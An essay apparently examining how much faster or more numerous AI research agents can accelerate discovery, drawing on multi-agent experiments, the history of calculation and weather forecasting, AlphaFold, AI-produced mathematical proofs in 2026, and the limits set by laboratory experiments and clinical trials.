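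Putting all the agents in one team with a shared forum for their notes didn't solve the problem. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried large teams, the average score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Agents in a team copy each other's best solutions, which spreads good ideas quickly but can leave them all pursuing the same approach. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new solution within ten minutes.

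Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%, and beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On a difficult proof, the best of 100 independent agents scored 19 points out of 100 and the best of the ten teams scored 55. On some tasks, Wang and colleagues also gave each team a manager, who assigned the work and collected the results. This made the teams worse because the other agents had to wait for the manager, which in effect lengthened the critical path.

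Different arrangements of the same 100 agents thus gave very different results, as Trammell's idea of parallelization technology would predict. The fall between 64 and 100 agents is less certain, because Wang and colleagues ran each of the large team sizes only one to five times. The forum's index in the largest teams also listed only new and unread posts, so better software might move the peak.

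Microsoft researchers ran larger numbers of agents by letting them choose their own tasks without a manager. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents rebuild existing programs from scratch within six hours. A single agent's version of pandoc, which converts documents between formats, passed 34% of the tests. The version built by 128 agents passed 51%, and the one built by 1,024 passed 55%.

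The same experiment gives a rough estimate of λ. Teams of 8, 32 and 128 agents first passed more than 30% of the pandoc tests at the 90-, 60- and 30-minute checkpoints, respectively. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which gives a λ of ln 3/ln 16, or about 0.4. The checkpoints were half an hour apart, so the true value could be as low as 0.25 or well above 0.4. Rebuilding a known program is also easier to divide than research, since the agents can see from the start what the finished program has to do.

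Results from tasks closer to research are mixed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did better than a single agent on three of four tasks. They brought no gain on the fourth, research on training a small language model, which is the kind of problem Trammell had suggested. On a similar training task, *AutoScientists* (2026) attributes its improvement to three teams that explored the model's design, training schedule and optimizer at the same time. How agents divide the problem may matter more than their number.

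*ENPIRE* (2026) gave each agent its own physical robot to test ideas on. Larger groups of agents found a successful way to control the robots much sooner. This doesn't isolate the benefit of more thinking, because each additional agent came with another robot.

*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula that relates a team's score to its number of agents and working time. The formula matches the data closely and has diminishing returns to both. But it assumes that the score approaches 100% as either one grows without limit, so it couldn't have revealed a ceiling of the kind Trammell describes.

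Wang and colleagues compared running an agent for longer with adding a second agent on a machine-learning task. The comparison is relevant to speed because an agent that works for 12 hours does about as much thinking as an agent twice as fast would in six. Extending the session from six hours to 12 raised an agent's average score by only 0.7 points, from 52.0 to 52.7, while having two agents work together for six hours raised it by 5.4 points. Doubling the number of agents therefore helped much more than doubling their thinking time, which is the opposite of what Davidson and Houlden's equation predicts.

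The comparison covers only one task and one fairly small model. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* also found that agents slow down in long sessions, and that a team whose agents periodically discarded their sessions finished 15% ahead of ordinary parallel agents on one task. The agents may have got stuck on their early ideas, and if so, running them faster would only have got them stuck sooner. A researcher who can abandon a bad approach unaided should gain more from speed than these agents did.

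## What faster calculation has done for discovery

AI research agents are only a few years old, but people have been speeding up one kind of thinking, calculation, for four centuries. Because the steps of a calculation are fixed in advance, people could hand the work to printed tables, and later to machines, long before any machine could reason. The history of calculation shows what happens when one part of research becomes thousands and eventually billions of times faster while the rest does not.

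### Logarithms and the planets

In 1614 the Scottish landowner John Napier introduced logarithms, after more than 20 years of looking for ways to shorten arithmetic. National Museums Scotland quotes his complaint that the toil of calculation put most people off studying mathematics. The logarithm of a number is the power of some fixed base that equals the number. Multiplying two powers of the same base adds their exponents, so

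log(xy) = log x + log y

Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes 64 single-digit multiplications and a long addition. With a table of logarithms, an astronomer could instead look up the two numbers' logarithms, add them, and look up the number whose logarithm was the sum.

The astronomer Johannes Kepler routinely worked with numbers of six to eight figures. In a letter that Cooker mentions in *Johannes Kepler and his making of the Rudolphine Tables*, he claimed that logarithms had reduced months of arithmetic to days. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later remarked that they had doubled the life of the astronomer, according to ThatsMaths' *Marvellous Merchiston’s Logarithms* (2016). By Amdahl's law, logarithms could have doubled astronomers' speed only if calculation had taken up at least half their time. Laplace was paying a compliment and hadn't measured anything, but half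 seems plausible for somebody like Kepler.

Kepler used logarithms for his Rudolphine Tables of 1627, which let readers work out where the planets would be on any date. Older tables put planets up to 5 degrees from their true positions, ten times the width of the full moon. Kepler reduced the error to about 0.05 degrees. Most of this hundredfold improvement probably came from the measurements he inherited from Tycho Brahe, the best naked-eye measurements of the time, and from his own discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse, which he published in 1609, five years before Napier's book on logarithms. Logarithms made it practical to work out what the ellipses implied for every planet.

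Faster calculation did not speed up the rest of Kepler's work on the Rudolphine Tables. He had nearly finished the manuscript by the end of 1624, but he then had to travel between cities to collect unpaid wages and find paper and a printer. During a siege in 1626, a fire destroyed all the printed sheets. The book came out almost three years after he had nearly completed the calculations.

Astronomers replaced the tables about a century later, once telescopic sights allowed measurements 100 times more precise than those made with the naked eye. John Flamsteed spent decades at Greenwich checking the positions of stars with such instruments. According to Cooker, the greater precision also multiplied the calculation needed to prepare new tables.

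### From human computers to ENIAC

Until the 1940s, a computer was usually a person who calculated for a living. During the Second World War, the US Army needed firing tables that told gunners how to aim. About 75 young women at the University of Pennsylvania calculated them, and each type of gun required about 1,800 trajectories, according to Lifehacker Australia.

A skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out a shell's 60-second trajectory, as Weik (1961) reports in *The ENIAC Story*. A mechanical device called a differential analyzer took 15 minutes. ENIAC, an electronic computer that the US Army commissioned in 1943, took 30 seconds, which made it about 2,400 times as fast as the person.

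One person spending 20 hours on each trajectory would need about 18 working years to calculate 1,800 of them. ENIAC could calculate them in 15 hours, but preparing it for a new problem took weeks of setting switches, plugging in cables and checking the result. If the preparation took two weeks, the calculation was only about 4% of the total time, so even an infinitely fast ENIAC would have finished only slightly sooner. In 1948 engineers changed the machine so that the cables could stay in place between problems, which saved considerable time. The university had not finished assembling ENIAC until the autumn of 1945, after the war had ended.

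### How much improvement came from computing power

The most systematic attempt to measure what faster machines contributed is by Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and fitted a line of the form

performance = a + b log₁₀(computing power)

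Here b is the gain from ten times as much computing power. The line accounts for 49% to 94% of the variation in performance, and the paper credits that share to computing power.

The last column of the table comes from a stricter test that compares each change in computing power with the accompanying change in performance, so two trends that merely rise together no longer count as evidence.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained | Share explained in the stricter test |
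|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 24% |
| Temperature three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 37% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 18% |

In every field, steady gains took exponentially more computing power. The error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. It fell by a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in computing power, so the full improvement corresponds to roughly 300 million times as much computing power. Such progress was affordable only because the price of computing kept falling, and Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow as chips improve more slowly.

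Small improvements in a prediction can take much more calculation. If each player in a chess game has ten possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Each doubling of a weather model's resolution takes about eight times as much calculation. The leading European model went from a resolution of 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by this rule took about 13,000 times as much.

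How disappointing this looks depends partly on the units, as it did with ideas and transistors. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player with a 242-point lead scores about 80%, or four points for every one the opponent gets. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplied this ratio by four, which sounds better than adding 242 points.

The shares of 49% to 94% credited to computing power are more doubtful. Over the same decades, programmers improved their methods and weather services launched satellites. Because computing power was rising at the same time, it gets credit for those gains too. In the stricter test, the share falls sharply in every area except protein folding, where it is based on four observations. For weather forecasts more than three days ahead, the effect is no longer statistically significant.

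Thompson and colleagues reply that the stricter test requires new hardware to improve results immediately, although programmers need time to make use of it. Their main evidence that computing power caused the gains comes from experiments. Before buying a computer twice as fast, a weather service can let its existing one run for two hours instead of one and see whether the forecast improves. Such tests show that more computing power helps, but not that it produced 94% of the improvement.

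Two other results in the same study suggest that methods mattered a great deal. A modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played as well as Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat. And when scientists gave an unchanged protein-folding program ten times as much computing power, its scores on the hardest proteins rose by only about 3%, so most of the gain in that field must have come from new methods that could use the extra power.

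### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting has the longest record of using faster calculation. The basic idea is to divide the atmosphere into boxes, measure the wind, pressure, temperature and humidity in each, and use the laws of physics to calculate how these will change over the next few minutes. Repeating the calculation from the new values extends the forecast further ahead.

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to forecast the weather by hand and published the result in 1922. He calculated that surface pressure would change by 145 hectopascals in six hours, an absurd result equal to about a seventh of normal air pressure (Donner, Schubert and Somerville, *The Development of Atmospheric General Circulation Models*). Richardson imagined employing 64,000 human computers to keep up with the weather, but with the same method and data they would only have produced the same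 wrong answer sooner.

Lewis Fry Richardson's forecasting equations allowed fast waves that hardly matter for the weather, and small errors in his starting data set off enormous waves of this kind. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) explains that the meteorologist Jule Charney found simplified equations in the late 1940s that left these waves out. This also saved a great deal of calculation. A forecast becomes unstable if the fastest wave can travel too far in one time step, so without fast waves the steps could be longer and fewer were needed.

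In 1950 Charney and four colleagues ran simplified weather equations on ENIAC. In 33 days and nights they produced four 24-hour forecasts on a grid of 19 by 16 points. Each forecast took about 24 hours, so the team could just keep pace with the weather. John von Neumann, the mathematician who had started the project, estimated that the same calculations would have taken five years by hand. Two years later another computer needed five minutes per forecast.

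The first computer forecasts were only modestly good. Lynch recreated them and found that assuming the weather would stay the same gave a similar or lower average error in three of the four cases, although the computer was better at predicting how pressure patterns would change. Regular computer forecasts began by the mid-1950s. More elaborate models with several atmospheric layers at first performed so poorly that forecasters went back to single-layer models, which remained useful for almost a decade.

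*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts prepared its weather forecasts, using models that took in about 10 million observations a day. No set of instruments covers the whole atmosphere, so the centre uses data assimilation, which adjusts its previous short forecast to agree as closely as possible with the new observations, giving more weight to the reliable ones.

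The model then calculates ten days of weather in 10-minute steps, for 2 million columns of air. Clouds and turbulence are often too small for the grid, so the model uses approximate formulas for them. Because small errors in the starting conditions grow, the centre also runs 50 coarser forecasts from slightly different starting points. If 35 of them predict rain, the chance of rain is about 70%. Together, the forecasts took about 40 billion column calculations, which had to finish in about two and a half hours so that the results were ready before the weather they predicted.

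Weather forecasts have improved by about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Computing power grew about tenfold every five years over the same period, or about a hundredfold for each extra day.

Magnusson and Källén (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, attribute the improvement in forecasts to better models, better data assimilation and more observations. Bauer and colleagues think it is hard to say how much each contributed, because each makes the others more useful. For example, a more accurate model produces a better first guess, which allows the use of observations that would otherwise be too hard to interpret.

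The southern hemisphere is mostly ocean and has far fewer weather stations than the northern, so its weather forecasts used to be clearly worse, even though the same global model on the same computer produces both. After 1999 they almost caught up, because new data assimilation methods could make full use of satellite data. More computing power alone had not closed the gap, although the new methods also need a lot of it.

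An experiment on one bad forecast supports the same conclusion. Six-day forecasts for 15 February 2014 were badly wrong over Europe, and researchers suspected that the error came from the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. They reran the forecast while keeping conditions in that region close to what had happened, and the error over Europe fell by about half.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

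A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence of amino acids is now cheap, but determining the shape in a laboratory takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more. No computer could try every possible shape, since a medium-sized protein might have 10³⁰⁰ of them.

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in late 2020, predicts many protein shapes almost as accurately as experiments determine them. Researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions in July 2021. The program learned to make them from structures that laboratories had already solved. Laboratories have solved about 130,000 structures since the 1970s, as Hill and Stein (2026) note in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. At $100,000 each, those experiments would total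 $13 billion. No increase in computing power could have replaced this collection in 2020.

Hill and Stein found that laboratories kept solving protein structures at almost the same rate even after predictions became nearly free. Many laboratories now use a prediction as a starting template when they interpret their X-ray data. Among proteins with no similar solved structure, the use of templates rose by 21 percentage points, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. Hill and Stein caution that solving structures at the same rate as before may not be the best use of laboratories, because specialists may prefer to continue the work they trained for.

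Hill and Stein also looked for effects on other research by comparing proteins whose structure was already known with proteins whose first structure came from AlphaFold. Only 8% of the 570,000 proteins in their sample had an experimental structure beforehand. Basic research on the newly predicted proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to the others. Early drug research on them did not rise in the three years after the release, although those results are noisy. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists must first learn more about what these proteins do.

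The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) gives a more favourable assessment. It analysed 5 million publications, patents and protein structures and estimated that 218,000 articles had used AlphaFold 2 in their methods. Google DeepMind (2025) reports from this analysis that researchers who use the program submit over 40% more new experimental structures. DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the method and the report. According to research that Hill and Stein cite, highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, so some of the 40% difference may predate it. This is a bigger problem than DeepMind's support. Hill and Stein's comparison of proteins largely avoids it, so their smaller and more uneven effects deserve more weight.

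Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* describes AlphaFold as suited to problems that hold back a whole field, have a huge number of possible solutions, and come with enough data to train on. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because few fields have spent fifty years depositing expensive results in a public database.

### Where the limit went

Faster calculation removed the limit almost completely in chess. The rules contain all the information a program needs, so nobody had to measure anything. By 2021 the best program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached. Spending on chess computers peaked around the 1996 and 1997 matches with Kasparov, then fell because programmers no longer needed such expensive machines. Faster calculation did almost as much for firing tables, since the physics was well understood and test firings supplied the remaining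 numbers.

In astronomy, weather forecasting and protein science, researchers still lacked methods or data after calculation became faster. The two shortages have different implications for faster thinking. Kepler's ellipse and Charney's simplified equations were products of thought, and a faster thinker might have found them earlier. The data assimilation method that helped forecasts for the southern hemisphere catch up with those for the northern took more than ten years to develop, and much of that time was presumably spent on mathematics and programming. Where methods were the limit, the gains from faster calculation probably understate what faster thinking of every kind could do.

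Faster thinking alone could not have overcome weather forecasting's shortage of data. A fast thinker could have designed a better satellite or worked out where new measurements would help most, but somebody would still have had to build and launch the satellite. In 2015 Bauer and colleagues wrote that a shortage of observations was still holding forecasts back, especially observations of winds over the tropics, which cover about half the Earth. They wanted a radar that could measure those winds from orbit, but no operational satellite carried one.

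## Mathematics, where thinking is almost the only input

A mathematical proof is a chain of steps that each follow from axioms or earlier theorems, so it needs no measurements, reagents or patients. Because thinking takes up nearly all the time between a question and its answer, Amdahl's law places almost no limit on the speedup that better or faster thinking could bring.

Computers can also check proofs. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI writes out a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step obeys the rules of logic. Freer and Subramanian explain in *Lean* (2026) that readers have to trust only the kernel, not whoever wrote the proof. Later proofs can reuse theorems from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which is why Lean gets easier to use as more researchers contribute, according to the Simons Foundation's *From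 Trust to Verification* (2026).

Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one people care about. If a definition of a prime number accidentally included 1, Lean would accept a correct proof based on that definition. People still have to compare the formal statement with the original question.

### What AI proved in 2026

In late 2025 AI was making small improvements to known results. Mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it slightly improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months. In February 2026 an OpenAI model attempted ten research-level problems that experts had already solved. OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of the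 model's proofs were probably correct.

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although the force driving it stays smooth.

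On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

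On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a known set at the negative even integers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof, as Mint reports in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

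Google DeepMind followed on 2 December with two papers in number theory. One proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) credits a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 and guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Computers checked the main theorems.

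### Speed, numbers and ability

OpenAI published enough about its Navier–Stokes run to separate the speed of the agents from their number. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens. That is about 13 million tokens per agent, or an average of 41 per second, which is slightly below the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent at that pace would have needed about a century to write as much. Even at 750 tokens per second, the top speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast service, it would have needed five and a half years.

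At 41 tokens per second, each agent wrote about 12 times as fast as people speak. If people think at roughly the pace of speech, which nobody has established, 10,000 equally able people working without sleep could have done the same work in about six weeks. The difference between six weeks and four days hardly matters after a wait of 90 years, but no university could have assembled 10,000 such people.

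OpenAI hasn't reported how a smaller group would have done, so the run doesn't show how many of the 10,000 agents were necessary. Nearly 100 agents had needed about 50 hours for a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes in more detail who did what in a smaller effort. In August a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. He asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they showed that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%.

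Two of the 60 agents developed the key ideas, 13 others contributed to them, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The other 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. They contributed nothing directly, but nobody could have picked out the successful agents in advance. The staff member mostly sent messages such as "keep going".

Running many agents on the same problem seems to have mattered much less in October. Engadget reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat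 the results.

Some of the best-known results were exceptions to this procedure, as The Free Press Journal notes in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. One of them, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, rules out zeros of the zeta function in a certain region. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see even this weaker result in his lifetime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

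If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, the 4,000 problems took about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or 32 hours for each of the 372 successes. One machine working through them in order would have taken 500 days, but the company could work on all of them at once because the problems don't depend on one another.

Better model ability probably explains most of the change during the year. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that in August OpenAI obtained new results on ten long-open problems with roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. Many people could have paid $200 per problem a year earlier, but the models of the time couldn't have used that much thinking nearly as well. A newer model began training on 28 August and had solved more than 100 open problems by 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.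 The company also switched its Navier–Stokes agents to an improved version partway through the run.

People contributed a good deal to the two most famous proofs. The Navier–Stokes proof relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They had combined infinitely many smooth layers into a flow that breaks down, but the combination could make the driving force irregular. OpenAI's staff also moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes after the success with Euler, and passed useful ideas from one group of agents to another.

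Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the project took about six weeks, and Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

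### Checking, reading and understanding

Once AI made proofs easy to produce, mathematicians ran short of time to read them. At a week each, a specialist would need about 14 working years to read all 722 of the October manuscripts. The Riemann proof alone would take 200 days to read at one line per second without a break. Some AI proofs are also badly written. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who worked with Alpöge on the Euler equations, called the first one Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

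Checking the logic has become less of an obstacle because AI has also made it much easier to write proofs in Lean. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a multi-year community effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic reports that Claude formalized it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines. Once a proof is in Lean, checking it takes very little time. Two independent programs accepted the Riemann proof in about 28 minutes and 3 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

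Alpöge found the Riemann proof in six weeks and others checked it in a day, but mathematicians expect to spend months working out how it works. The mathematician James Maynard says that no human yet fully understands it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge warns that his own account of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense".

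In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that AI companies harm the field by using famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they regard solutions as a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Terence Tao, one of the 25, had told CNN that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was like jumping from the first ten minutes of a film to the last ten (KSL, *OpenAI says it has solved one of math's*). Mathematicians value hard problems partly because they expect to invent new methods while working on them.

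A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Mathematicians had proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or a more general version of it. Alpöge proved both, so those results now hold without the assumption. He expects others to simplify the argument enormously, and AI could help with that too. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem, said he was thrilled by the solution.

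The medallists' objection seems stronger for Navier–Stokes than for the Riemann hypothesis. A real fluid is made of molecules, so its speed can't grow without limit as it does in the equations. The proof has no immediate practical use, and most of its value lies in what people can learn from it.

Mathematicians also disagree about how to assign credit for work done with AI. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The outcome could affect how well people understand AI's results, because fewer mathematicians will explain a machine's proof if they get no credit for it.

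AI also needs problems to work on. Mathematicians built up the stock of famous open problems over generations, and AI is now using it up quickly. Somebody has to decide which new questions are worth asking, and a proof checker can't help with that.

### P versus NP

P versus NP, another of the Millennium problems, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Anyone can quickly check a completed Sudoku, but nobody knows a fast method for solving every very large one. Proofs of a given length are also easy to check, so if the answer were yes, there would be a fast method for finding any reasonably short proof. Most specialists expect the answer to be no, written P ≠ NP.

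The question was still open in early December 2026. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote on his blog in November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Lance Fortnow, another theoretical computer scientist, sees no good approach. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he stands by his old prediction that he won't live to see a proof by a person or a machine. He isn't dismissive of AI, and had called the Navier–Stokes result "an incredible accomplishment" in his blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

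If Fortnow is right, running today's models faster or in greater numbers won't be enough, because they would have no promising strategy to pursue. OpenAI's agents attempted all the open Millennium problems in September, using about 300 billion tokens, more than half of them on questions other than Navier–Stokes. The company's October release contained no solution to the remaining five problems.

However, one of those five was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved the following month. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to a Yudkowsky post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. One model's failure to solve a problem is therefore weak evidence that the next model will fail.

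### Why mathematics is a special case

The results of 2026 are strong evidence that thinking was the binding constraint on solving problems in mathematics. Hundreds of open problems were solved within months, without new instruments or data, when companies could supply more and better thinking. Higher serial speed contributed less.

A mathematician can test an idea by thinking about it, whereas a chemist has to run the reaction. This difference also affects how good AI can become at a subject. A model can practise on huge numbers of proofs because a computer can check each one quickly, but a clinical trial may take years to show whether a single guess was right. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so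 a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

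## Experiments and trials that thinking cannot hurry

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the best-known argument that most of science is unlike mathematics. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he describes a scenario popular among people who expected AI to transform the world almost overnight. A newly built AI takes a few hours to work out how proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories that make them, and two days later receives parts that assemble themselves into a tiny machine. The scenario rests on the belief that people only have to think well enough about a problem to solve it, which Kelly calls "thinkism".

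Kelly objects that many of the facts needed to stop ageing or cure cancer haven't been discovered yet. Nobody could find out how a cell ages by reading everything ever published about cells, because nobody has done the experiments that would settle it. Experiments on living things also take time, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. He thinks computer models don't remove the problem, because researchers have to test them against the real systems, which don't run any faster.

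Kelly expects AI to speed up science considerably, but not instantly. His critics mostly accept that thinking can't replace every experiment, but disagree with him about how many it can replace.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

Scientists sometimes already have the data they need. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of general relativity. In 1911, Einstein predicted how much the sun bends starlight, but his figure was half the correct value. He fixed it by thinking, before anyone had measured the effect, and astronomers confirmed the new figure during an eclipse in 1919. A careful physicist could have accepted his finished theory of 1915 without waiting for the eclipse, because it explained a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong.

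The example is a good one, but it relied on data on Mercury that had already taken more than a century of observation to collect. CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists now use to edit genes, is a similar case in biology. Biologists saw it in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise what they could do with it. A better thinker would probably have realised this sooner, though biologists spent some of those years on experiments to find out what CRISPR did in bacteria.

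*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that good thinkers need surprisingly little data. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which holds about 168 bits. But they could do this only because they had seen Napoleon before and could use the picture to choose among faces they knew. They would have learned very little from a similar picture of a stranger. Ageing research seems closer to the case of the stranger.

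Better thinking can also reduce the number of rounds of experiments. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude designed small proteins meant to stick to 15 target proteins, a common early step towards a medicine. Two companies made and tested the designs. Claude found working proteins for 14 of the targets, and 22% to 35% of its designs worked, compared with the usual 10% to 15%.

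In laboratory tests, 40% of Claude's designs bound to a target called RBX1, against 3.7% of entries in an earlier competition. If each design succeeds or fails independently, a batch of 30 at the lower rate has about a two in three chance of containing at least one binder, so a laboratory would need to test 1.5 batches on average to find one. At the higher rate, one batch is almost always enough, which saves half a batch on average, or perhaps a couple of weeks. The saving would be larger for harder targets, but none of Claude's 90 designs for one bacterial protein clearly worked, and nobody could have known that without testing them.

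This test is quite close to the beginning of Kelly's scenario. Claude designed the proteins in sessions of 24 to 48 hours, work that takes a specialist weeks or months. Testing them still took weeks. If design used to take six weeks and testing four, cutting design to two days would make the whole cycle a little over twice as fast, and testing would take up nearly all the remaining time.

Simulation can replace experiments where scientists already know the rules. Engineers can train software to control a robot in a simulated room because they understand gravity and friction well. Nobody understands the human body nearly as well, so a simulated patient would be reliable only for effects that had already been measured. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, also depended on decades of laboratory measurements.

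Researchers can also run experiments side by side. *Think Twice* describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. This makes a search through many compounds much shorter, although no single result arrives sooner.

Studying more people at once could shorten some trials of drugs against ageing. Suppose a drug cuts deaths among 70-year-olds by a tenth, and 2% of them normally die each year. In a trial with 500 people in each group, researchers would expect 10 deaths without the drug and 9 with it after a year, a difference that chance could easily explain. With 50,000 in each group, they would expect 1,000 and 900. Chance alone typically moves that difference by about 44, so a gap of 100 would be fairly good evidence after a single year. But if people had to take the drug from the age of 40 to benefit at 70, adding volunteers would not shorten the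 wait. Researchers would need an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, that reliably predicts how long people live. They could look for one in old frozen samples, but they would still have to show that a drug that changes the sign also delays death.

### A medicine from target to approval

The table divides the development of an ordinary medicine into four kinds of work. The stage lengths are round numbers close to common industry estimates, but the division within each stage is an assumption made for illustration. Time with patients includes finding volunteers, treating them and waiting for results.

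| Stage | Months | Thinking | Laboratory | Patients | Review and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule that acts on the target | 30 | 9 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Improve the molecule | 24 | 6 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Test its safety in animals | 12 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
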